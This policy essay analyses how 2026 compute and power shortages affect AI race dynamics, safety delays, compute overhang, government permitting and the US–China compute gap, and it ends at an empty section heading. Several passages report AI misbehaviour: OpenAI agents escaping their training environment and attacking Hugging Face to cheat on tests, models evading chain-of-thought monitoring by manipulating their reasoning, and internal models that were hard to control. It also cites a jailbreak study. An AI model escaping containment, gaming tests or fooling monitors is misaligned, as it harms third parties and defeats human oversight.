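
### How developers behave when capacity is short

The clearest reported case of safety work losing out on compute predates the 2026 shortage. OpenAI promised 20% of its secured compute to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable future AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a press report that OpenAI broke this promise, and notes that it disbanded the team in 2024. This is consistent with the idea that developers prioritize speed when compute is limited. But one broken promise doesn't show that scarcity was the reason, and developers don't publish the figures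 that would show whether safety teams lost compute in 2026.

Competition for power and chips is much easier to observe. Companies file early for grid connections they may never use, pay a premium for turbine delivery slots and reserve memory years ahead. Much of this is ordinary caution, since a buyer that waits may get nothing. Scarcity also gives companies a motive to keep capacity away from rivals.

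Suppose a gigawatt of capacity is worth $10 billion a year to a developer in its own business, and the developer would lose another $3 billion a year in sales if a rival got it instead (both numbers are invented). When capacity is plentiful, the developer will pay no more than $10 billion, because the rival can simply rent another gigawatt. When capacity is scarce, outbidding the rival also protects those sales, so the developer will pay up to $13 billion. If both developers are in this position, they may bid the price up to $13 billion. The supplier gets the extra money, and one of the developers still doesn't get the capacity.

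Long contracts can keep capacity from rivals even when the buyer doesn't intend that. Anthropic, for example, had just paid heavily for short-term compute and had good reason to avoid doing so again, so its very large lease commitments don't show that it meant to deprive rivals of compute. A developer that held capacity it couldn't use and refused to rent it out would be better evidence of preemption.

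In the best-known deals, SpaceX, Google and Amazon all supply compute to Anthropic while competing with it. This suggests that denying compute to rivals is not their main goal, since they would otherwise have turned the business down.

A developer can outbid its rivals for chips and still test its models carefully, but long contracts can make that care more expensive. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized revenue in the third quarter. It can cancel some of these commitments under certain conditions, but it will probably need to keep growing quickly to pay for the rest. If it held back a finished model for three months, it would lose sales while still having to make these payments. By encouraging developers to sign such contracts, the shortage has probably made it harder for them to slow down.

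The pace of releases is a more direct sign of intensity, and the shortage didn't visibly slow it. Google introduced two highly ranked Gemini 4 models within about a month in the fall of 2026, and Anthropic's models kept improving quickly. But frequent releases may just mean that AI is speeding up research, or that each release is a smaller step. A slower pace would be just as hard to interpret, because a developer short of chips may delay a model it can't serve to customers and do no further testing in the meantime.

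A better measure would be how the time between finishing a model and releasing it changes when a rival is about to release something comparable. If developers regularly shortened their testing then, that would be strong evidence of racing. Outsiders usually know the release date but not when training ended or how much testing the developer originally planned.

### Could stable leads calm the race?

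Some people might still expect scarcity to calm competition eventually. A very large data center takes years to build, and outsiders can follow its progress in satellite images and permit filings. A developer that has secured much more capacity than its rivals can therefore see that they won't catch up soon, and can be careful without losing its lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* similarly argues that a bigger lead over China gives the United States less reason to race, so speeding up early could let it go more slowly later.

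The models partly support this view. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. The toy example gives a similar result if the two firms' 180 units of compute are split 120 to 60 instead of equally. The larger firm then uses 28% of its compute for speed and the smaller one 38%, compared with 33% each under an equal split. The chance that the winner's AI is safe rises from 60% to about 67%, because the larger firm wins 60% of the time and uses more than twice as much compute for safety as the smaller one. However, the smaller firm cuts its safety compute by a larger proportion than its total compute falls.

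Jensen and colleagues find that giving one firm slightly cheaper compute can make a disaster more likely, if safety becomes hard enough to achieve as performance improves. Only a very large advantage makes the race almost completely safe, because the other firms can then hardly compete. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A leader that earned more from a more capable model would have a reason to keep improving it even without close rivals.

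An experiment with people gives weak support for the idea that position matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a participant could choose a safe option that moved them one step or an unsafe option that moved them one and a half. The unsafe option also paid more immediately, but it increased the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

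In the tests the researchers had planned in advance, participants chose the unsafe option about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one.

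The evidence about leads is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely when both participants had just played safe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen the unsafe option, being ahead if anything made another unsafe choice more likely. Participants in the experiment also risked only their own payoff, whereas a serious AI disaster would hurt competitors and everyone else too.

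A more practical objection is that leads in computing capacity aren't very stable and aren't a good guide to leads in capability. Anthropic gained a large data center within a month by renting it from a rival, while Meta's models trailed Anthropic's despite similar compute. Developers of open-weight models have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. A developer whose construction plans put it two years ahead in capacity therefore can't assume that it could slow down for two years without falling behind.

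Outsiders can also see a data center without knowing what its owner has trained inside. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing everyone's capability is dangerous when the top teams turn out to be nearly level. The five leading American developers had fairly similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025, so they might mainly learn from each other's visible capacity that the race is close.

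A clear lead would also do little to make the developers behind it compete less intensely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the leader pauses, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The pause gives the leader some time but uses up its lead.

Statements by the companies' leaders suggest that none of them feels secure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon expressed support. A developer with a comfortable lead could have slowed down without waiting for the others. Public statements are weak evidence, though, and critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the established companies. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop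 AI. Gan's model implies that such audits can reduce the danger somewhat but don't change each lab's incentive to speed up.

The best test of the two views would be a long delay that hits only one leading developer. If a stable lead makes developers compete less intensely, those ahead of the delayed developer should test their finished models for longer and give their safety teams more compute. If scarcity mainly adds pressure, they should keep their old schedules while the delayed developer shortens its testing to catch up. OpenAI's missing campus in New Mexico is probably too small a loss to show either effect. It would be a much better test if SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease in 2027, because Anthropic would have three months to replace more than 220,000 chips and its rivals would probably know about it.

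## Do infrastructure delays give safety work usable time?

A safety window is a period in which AI capabilities advance more slowly than they otherwise would and safety work can use the extra time. A late data center or a memory shortage creates one only under fairly demanding conditions. The delay must slow research as well as sales, and it must affect every close rival, because a developer that falls behind alone has a reason to hurry. Developers must see the delay coming early enough to plan, and their safety teams must be able to work without the missing compute. Someone must also decide to spend the time on safety.

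### Does a shortage slow research or sales?

During the shortage of spring 2026, Anthropic limited its subscribers most tightly at peak hours. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that user demand spikes when people are awake, while training runs continuously. So a developer that is short of chips at midday may still have some to spare for experiments at night.

Heim also mentioned reports that about 60% of compute went to research and development. With that split, a developer that has 20% less compute than it planned could maintain its planned research by halving the compute it uses to serve customers. Doing so would lose it a lot of revenue, so it would probably cut some research too. But the developer chooses what to cut, and in a close race it has good reason to protect research.

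Epoch AI points out that research would continue even if compute stopped growing, because companies can train new models on the chips they already have. If compute grows half as fast as usual for a year, progress probably falls three to six months behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a longer delay, of a year or two before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers use the time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). To provide one extra year, a shortage would have to halve compute growth at every leading developer for two to four years.

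### Can developers see the delay coming?

Power and permit delays usually affect one site at a time. They are also hard to predict, so a safety team could hardly plan a research program around them. For example, SemiAnalysis's forecast date for OpenAI's New Mexico campus moved by more than a year and a half within three months.

A memory shortage is more likely to give safety work usable time, because it affects every chip designer and will probably last for years. But leading developers can prepare for a shortage they foresee by reserving supply early or outbidding smaller companies. When they do this successfully, the shortage mostly slows the smaller companies. These tactics will stop working once the leaders use most of the world's compute, perhaps between 2027 and 2029. A delay that gives all the leaders time for safety work at once is more likely in those years than it was in 2026.

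### What happens when the delay ends

Compute overhang is compute that builds up unused or underused during a delay, and that developers can then apply all at once. Suppose a developer's compute triples every year, which means that it grows 1.73-fold every six months. If growth stops for six months, the developer ends up with 58% of the compute it would otherwise have had. What happens next depends on whether the missing chips exist. Here the developer starts with 100 units:

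| | End of month 6, before new power arrives | Right after new power arrives | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 173 | 173 | 300 |
| Chips arrive on time, power arrives late | 100 | 173 | 300 |
| Factories never make the chips | 100 | 100 | 173 |

If the delay affected only the power, the developer switches on all the waiting chips together and its compute jumps 1.73-fold. This puts the developer back on trend, although it has lost six months of experiments. If the factories never made the chips, compute resumes growing from 100 units without a jump, and the developer stays six months behind permanently.

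The jump in this example is fairly small. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, 1.73 times as much training compute by itself makes a model's time horizon about 28% longer. That equals roughly a month of progress at the pace METR has measured since 2024, or a little over two months at the older, slower pace. A three-year freeze would be more serious because compute would then jump 27-fold and the time horizon would become about 4.5 times as long, equal to six months of progress at the recent pace or fourteen at the older one.

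The effect of a delay depends on the type of bottleneck as well as its length. A late substation can leave chips waiting in a warehouse, as happened to Microsoft in 2025, while a memory shortage leaves no chips to stockpile. Even when power is late, the owner can often send the chips to another site or postpone the order. Large campuses also open in phases, so their chips don't all start running on the same day.

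A delay that a developer chooses is more likely to create an overhang than one caused by infrastructure, because its suppliers keep installing chips while it waits. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If its compute is quadrupling every year, it will have about 17% more after six weeks. Using all of the added compute for the training run would recover about nine days of progress, so most of the delay would remain.

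### Do pauses create dangerous jumps?

People have argued about overhang since at least 2023, when campaigners called for a pause in AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sets out the case against a simple six-month pause. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, and afterwards every company would rush to train models that used six months of improvements at once. This sudden jump would be worse than gradual progress, which lets developers find and fix faults in relatively simple systems. A country that paused alone would also give its rivals time to catch up.

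This argument is probably stronger now than in 2023, because AI systems do more of the research and could produce new methods while the chips sit unused. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, but the improvements help only in training runs larger than the developer can manage during the freeze. After six months, better methods would contribute a factor of 1.73 and the unused chips another 1.73, so effective compute would triple at once. The time horizon would grow by about 65% instead of 28%. Safety teams would have tested their precautions only on the older, weaker models.

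The best argument on the other side is that developers can't easily skip steps. For example, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue and speed up research, so a pause takes away some of the money and tools the developer would need to catch up. *Cruxes for overhang* therefore predicts that a developer that restarts training will end up somewhere between resuming its old growth rate and returning fully to trend, though where in that range is uncertain.

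The historical record partly supports the skeptics. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger (2023) looked for technologies that stood still and then jumped back to their old trend, but found no clear cases. Land speed records came closest, but the effect was partial and few people were working on them. Heninger adds in the discussion that the United States Navy showed something similar between the world wars, though the other great powers' navies did not. These comparisons are only moderately reassuring, because few technologies have stopped while their most important input kept getting cheaper, so an overhang had few chances to appear.

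*Against argument from overhang risk* treats a shortage of hardware as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause, because developers would still face most of their other bottlenecks. A reader replied that chips would keep improving, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after three years. The reader assumed three new generations of gaming cards, each four times better than the last. AI chips have improved much more slowly. According to Epoch AI, they have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which comes to 2.2 times in three years.

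The remaining growth has to come from buying more chips. For compute to jump 27-fold after three years, developers would have to spend about twelve times as much on chips as they do now and leave the chips unused for training. They might do that under a legal ban on training, because they would still need chips to serve customers. In a chip shortage they couldn't, because the chips wouldn't exist. Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long ban that ends suddenly, but only a minor one to the claim that shortages give safety work more time.

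A gradual slowdown would avoid most of the problem. Halving the growth rate for a year reduces a developer's compute by as much as a six-month freeze, but if the missing chips were never made, there is no stockpile to switch on afterwards. AI Impacts similarly suggests that a limit on training should rise gradually instead of ending all at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down.

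### What safety teams can do without more chips

In his September essay, Amodei recalls that he used to ask people who wanted a pause what they would do with the extra time. He thinks they had no good answer in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. This makes a delay more useful than it would have been three years ago, and researchers can keep studying existing models even if the next one is late.

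Some of that work still needs a lot of compute. Testing a frontier model means running it on many long tasks. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, often involves running a large model repeatedly and training other networks to analyze it. Alignment training needs compute too. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that another AI system usually grades the model's actions against written principles, and that training then rewards the model accordingly. Pachocki also wants to train larger monitors that read a model's internal activity. A chip shortage would make all of this harder, unless the developer moved compute from something else.

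Other safety work depends mainly on people and time. Without many more chips, engineers can better secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and investigators can find out how a model got past its restrictions. Independent reviews also take time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and more chips would hardly have made it faster.

How much compute safety teams receive is hard to establish. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to its Superalignment team, a promise it reportedly broke. The promise may also have been smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. If the promise covered only compute secured by the end of 2023, it amounted to about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

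*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, as part of the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety work. A hundred people working for six weeks is about twelve person-years of work. New arrivals need time to learn the subject, so the benefit will be larger if they stay after January. Unlike a chip shortage, the transfer also takes people away from the teams that improve capabilities.

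A more fundamental objection is that safety research may need better models as well as more time. Pachocki observes that alignment has mostly advanced together with AI overall. His main example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This became possible only once models could reason this way. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim that better models help safety, but the example is real. If it is typical, a shortage that delays new models will also delay some safety methods.

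Pachocki also reports that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable as models improve, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. A delay would therefore extend the period in which this method still works, though it would also postpone the models that might lead to a replacement. The extra time is probably worth having, as long as researchers use it to look for that replacement.

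### Delays that developers chose

The clearest recent examples of developers making time for safety are self-imposed delays. In early August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, because it was much better at cybersecurity tasks than earlier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On August 18, the company explained the pause more fully in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both Astra's abilities and an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

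The agents had escaped OpenAI's closed training environment and attacked the site to cheat on their tests. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on Astra models for two weeks and put later training plans on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety. The company listed this work as securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' reasoning and advancing alignment research.

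It is hard to tell how much the two weeks achieved. In September Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he credited advances OpenAI had long been working on. A short pause is probably long enough to fix a specific security weakness, but unlikely to be long enough to develop a new alignment method.

Anthropic's delay is longer, and the company says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that he may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports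 that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit. The wait should slow progress only slightly, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model.

With a delay of this kind, the developer knows about it in advance, still has its chips, and has already decided how to use the time. Infrastructure delays often don't meet these conditions. The developer can also make the end date depend on results, whereas a delay caused by a late electrical transformer ends when the transformer arrives, whether or not the safety work is finished.

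A chosen delay is weak because rivals don't have to join it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives and researchers who believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. A leading company can wait longer than others without falling behind, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei began calling for a slower pace. Six weeks is well within the roughly four months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but it may be longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google. No developer has a lead as long as Amodei's extra year.

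Infrastructure delays could make chosen delays cheaper. Put simply,

start of training = the later of (compute ready, safety work finished)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new data center will be ready in month 6 and the safety work in month 4. The safety work could then run two months late without holding up training, or four months late if the data center slips to month 8. But if the safety work needs until month 9, the slip makes no difference, because the developer would have waited until then anyway. This assumes the developer is willing to wait for its safety team. A developer that starts training as soon as its chips are ready gains nothing from the delay unless it has kept the team working in the meantime.

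Pachocki expects confidence in safety monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. If he is right, late data centers will matter less to the pace of progress, because developers will already be waiting until they trust their monitoring. So far the evidence is a few safety delays lasting weeks, and Anthropic's large payments for compute give it a strong reason to keep such delays short.

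### The gap between internal and public models

A shortage can also delay a model's release without delaying its training. Suppose a developer normally releases each model two months after training it, and a lack of chips for serving customers adds another three months. If its internal models keep improving at the pace METR has measured since 2024, then on the day of release the best one will have a time horizon about 3.3 times as long as the public model's. Without the shortage, it would be 1.6 times as long.

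The extra three months could be useful for testing, since the finished model is available to study and the developer can't sell it widely yet. However, the developer's own researchers can use the model during that time, including to build its successor, so capabilities keep advancing inside the company while the public sees a slowdown. Customers and outside researchers might find faults that the developer missed, but they can't use the model yet.

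A large gap between unreleased and public models already existed in November 2026, apparently because of safety concerns rather than infrastructure delays. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

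These accounts come from anonymous employees, who may be more worried than their colleagues, but the companies' replies don't contradict the accounts. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because unreleased models carried it out.

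Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is holding back a model for safety or because it lacks the chips to serve it. The developer's choice of early customers might be a clue. A company short of chips would probably offer the model first to whoever pays most, whereas one worried about misuse would choose customers it trusts and restrict what they can do. Neither policy protects the company from its own model, so the developer also needs to limit what the model can reach during training and internal use. That was the purpose of OpenAI's work on its research environments in August.

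## Could governments pace the race through infrastructure, and would rivals abroad gain?

A government limit on construction could bind every developer at once, unlike a late electrical transformer or a delay that one company chooses. It could also last until some safety condition is met. As of December 2026, though, most US federal policy aims to shorten infrastructure delays. The usual objection to lengthening them is that China would take the lead.

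### Federal efforts to speed up building

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directs agencies to exempt more data center projects from full environmental review. It also directs them to fast-track permits for large projects, such as those that add more than 100 MW of demand, and to offer federal land to developers. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites that month, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

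An executive order has limited effect because states and counties issue most of the permits a data center needs, as Project Jupiter's delays in New Mexico showed. A developer on federal land can avoid most local zoning fights, but it still has to find power and chips.

The federal government has also tried to shorten the wait for grid connections. In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to write a national rule for connecting large users. According to the law firm White & Case, the proposal covered sites of 20 MW or more and would have charged them the full cost of the grid upgrades they required. Users willing to cut their demand at peak times could have completed their connection studies in as little as 60 days, according to Latitude Media.

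Instead of writing that rule itself, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority on June 18, 2026, to defend their existing terms or propose better ones. Its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), sets the threshold for a large user at 50 MW and doesn't change existing agreements. FERC also declined to claim authority over the connections themselves or to require a faster connection process. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that one commissioner promised FERC would impose solutions if the operators failed to find their own.

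The operators responded in mid-November. PJM (2026) proposed studying power plants and large users together in one year instead of two, and asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by about mid-March 2027. As of December 2026, there is no national rule, and PJM's plan still awaits approval. If FERC approves it in March, the first one-year study is unlikely to finish before the spring of 2028, and construction of the upgrades would come after that.

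PJM may not get that approval. In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have curtailed data centers that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues that the new plan would slow connections, which could happen if a data center withdrew and PJM had to restudy the power plants grouped with it.

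The other proposals mostly discourage speculation. MISO, which runs much of the Midwestern grid, proposes to charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000 and to make applicants pay for upgrades even if they never build (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter that draws on a law firm's analysis). A frontier developer would barely notice the fee, and would gain if speculators left the queue.

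Several grids would offer faster connections to users who accept interruptions. Automatic cuts would begin when the wholesale price reaches $25 per megawatt-hour on the SPP grid in the central states, or $250 in New England. OpenAI's average revenue works out to roughly $1,000 for each megawatt-hour its capacity could draw. No developer would want to switch off at those prices, so many would probably buy backup generators.

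FERC's orders also don't cover some of the most important sites. Texas's grid is exempt, so OpenAI's campuses at Abilene and in Shackelford County are unaffected. Memphis, home of the two Colossus data centers, gets its power from the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, which is outside the six regions. Linklaters, another law firm, notes that FERC left open the possibility of acting later on utilities outside those regions.

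### Proposals to slow it down

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards for the public. The bill has not become law. A few counties have enacted moratoriums, but mostly in places where frontier developers weren't building.

The SAFE AI Act targets capabilities rather than construction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

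Limiting capability growth would address the danger more directly than limiting buildings, but it would be harder to enforce because capability is harder to measure than megawatts. Regulators would need a measure that developers couldn't easily dispute, and METR already considers its own measurements unreliable for the longest tasks.

### What a building limit could control

Large data centers are hard to hide because there are few of them, they take a year or more to build, and their cleared land and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. It identified three zones built where villages had stood, and estimated that the campus has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI. Inspectors with access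 to utility records could estimate the site's power more precisely.

Satellite images can't show what the computers are doing. Horinger probably serves many kinds of customers, and the same chips can train a dangerous model, test its safety or run a translation service. A limit on construction would slow all of these uses.

A training run can also fit into a fairly small site. Suppose a run takes 10^26 operations, like a recent frontier model, and lasts three months. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second at peak and training achieves 40% of that, the run needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents. These would draw about 40 MW at Abilene's ratio of chips to power, or about 15 MW at the ratio planned for Shackelford. Both are below FERC's threshold for a large user. A cap on the largest sites would therefore restrict bigger runs, but developers could still repeat today's.

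A halt to new data center construction would leave existing compute running, and its owners could upgrade it. The Shackelford data center should have about 2.6 times as many H100-equivalents per gigawatt as the one in Abilene. If Abilene's cooling could handle newer chips, its owners could more than double its compute without adding buildings or power. The halt would also take time to have any effect, because projects already under way would keep opening for more than a year.

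Once in effect, a halt would favor companies that already own a lot of compute. Google could move chips from its other businesses to AI research. Anthropic would suffer more, because most of the capacity it has leased hasn't been built yet. A newcomer would have to persuade one of its future rivals to rent it chips. A limit that spared newcomers would need a way to share out existing capacity, such as an auction or a reserved quota.

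Developers could also build data centers abroad. OpenAI announced a 1 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and the same chips can train the same models there. The US government could prevent much of this by refusing export licenses, since American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips. This would make a domestic building limit much harder to avoid.

### China has more power than chips

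China's vast expansion of electricity generation could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States, according to The Straits Times (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). If power were the main limit everywhere, China would be in a strong position.

The Horinger site shows why power isn't enough. It has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center, and Cottier and Bye project that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. It is roughly comparable in electrical power to Colossus 1, which xAI opened in 2024. Part of the difficulty is that Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's, so China has to use some of its extra electricity to make up the difference.

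The bigger problem is the number of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a similar figure of 4% for 2026 and forecasts 2% for 2027. Huawei plans to put more compute into each chip and link more chips into each system, so its products should improve a lot by 2030, but Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch up.

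Export controls are a large part of the reason. The United States restricts the sale to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, Chinese factories struggle to make advanced chips in quantity, and they can't yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale. The controls probably work as well as they do because so few companies make these products, and nearly all of them are in the United States and allied countries.

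The controls leave gaps. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also legally rent chips, because the controls cover sales but not remote use. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close this rental gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

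Rented compute is now a large share of what Chinese developers use. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) cites an estimate in the South China Morning Post of about 1 million H100-equivalents of rented compute in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure roughly equals what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

Distillation also helps rivals abroad. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. People disagree about how much these developers gain. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official who calls distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

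In November 2026 Washington and the American developers moved against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six months, but this is one newsletter's estimate, made within weeks of the new measures. If the lead keeps growing, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers had depended on those routes.

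### How long would a slowdown have to last?

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. How long a slowdown would take to erase that gap depends on both countries' growth:

years to close the gap = log(gap) ÷ log(China's yearly growth factor ÷ America's)

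The table below assumes that American compute normally triples every year. "Halved" growth means 1.73-fold growth a year. Time is counted from when the slowdown takes effect, which could be more than a year after a law passes. The fivefold gap is a rough figure that counts rented chips as Chinese. The twofold gap is close to what Alexander expects if the United States sold China advanced chips freely.

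| Starting gap | US frozen, China triples yearly | US frozen, China doubles yearly | US growth halved, China triples yearly | US growth halved, China doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 16 years |
| 5 times | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 2.9 years | 11 years |
| 2 times | 8 months | 1 year | 1.3 years | 4.8 years |

China probably can't triple its compute every year with its own chips. If Nvidia's output triples while the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's falls from 4% to 2%, Huawei's output grows only 1.5-fold. The rented compute is set to nearly triple, so China's growth rate depends heavily on whether it can keep using foreign chips.

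The table also assumes that slower building in the United States doesn't help China directly, which may be wrong. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 10, and factories are about to send another 200 units to the United States. A construction freeze would leave those chips with no data centers to run in. If a tenth of them ended up serving Chinese developers, through foreign clouds or smuggling, China would gain 20 units. If its compute would otherwise have doubled to 20, it would finish the year with 40, and the US lead would shrink from tenfold to 2.5-fold. Without the diverted chips, the lead would still be fivefold. A freeze would therefore need tighter chip controls.

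A lead in models is easier to lose than a lead in compute. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one or two years, but in 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Halving compute growth for a year would probably set American developers back three to six months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, they could catch up with the best public American models within about a year, long before they had as much compute.

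Chinese developers would find it harder to pull ahead than to catch up, because copying and distillation stop helping once a developer reaches the frontier. They would then have to run their own experiments with a fraction of the American compute. American developers also have unreleased models well beyond their public ones, so their real lead is probably longer than four months. The claim that slowing down would hand China the lead is therefore fairly weak for a slowdown of a few months, but much stronger for a freeze of several years with loose export controls.

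### Staying ahead and staying safe

Anthropic's paper argues that democracies should stay ahead because powerful AI could let authoritarian governments repress people on a far greater scale. Anthropic calls for closing gaps in export controls and deterring distillation, which it hopes would secure a lead of 12–24 months by 2028. It warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate.

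It also argues that a Chinese lead would be less safe. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show a difference in published testing and resistance to misuse, but they are weaker evidence of whether either country's developers could control a much more capable system.

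Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policies it recommends. But a lead of one or two years over China would also allow the delay that Amodei has since called for. Getting developers to use that lead for safety would be difficult, because it would not ease the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Alexander reaches a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary safety laws that require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. He puts the cost of testing at about $25 million for a model that costs $25–75 billion to train, or roughly a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total closer to 1%. Adding another 1% for outside audits and tracking where chips are, he calculates that a tenfold advantage would fall to about 9.8-fold. If compute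 triples every year, a developer makes up a 2% loss in about a week.

He contrasts this with export policy. In projections he cites for 2026, the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggles chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continues, and only about twice as much if the US government allows sales of advanced chips to China. If those projections are even roughly right, anyone worried about losing to China should care far more about chip sales than about safety tests.

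Alexander's estimate doesn't cover a halt to construction, which would cost much more than 2%. It may also understate the effect of rules that make developers wait. Anthropic's voluntary delay lasted at least six weeks, far longer than the week his figures imply.

### What an agreed limit would need

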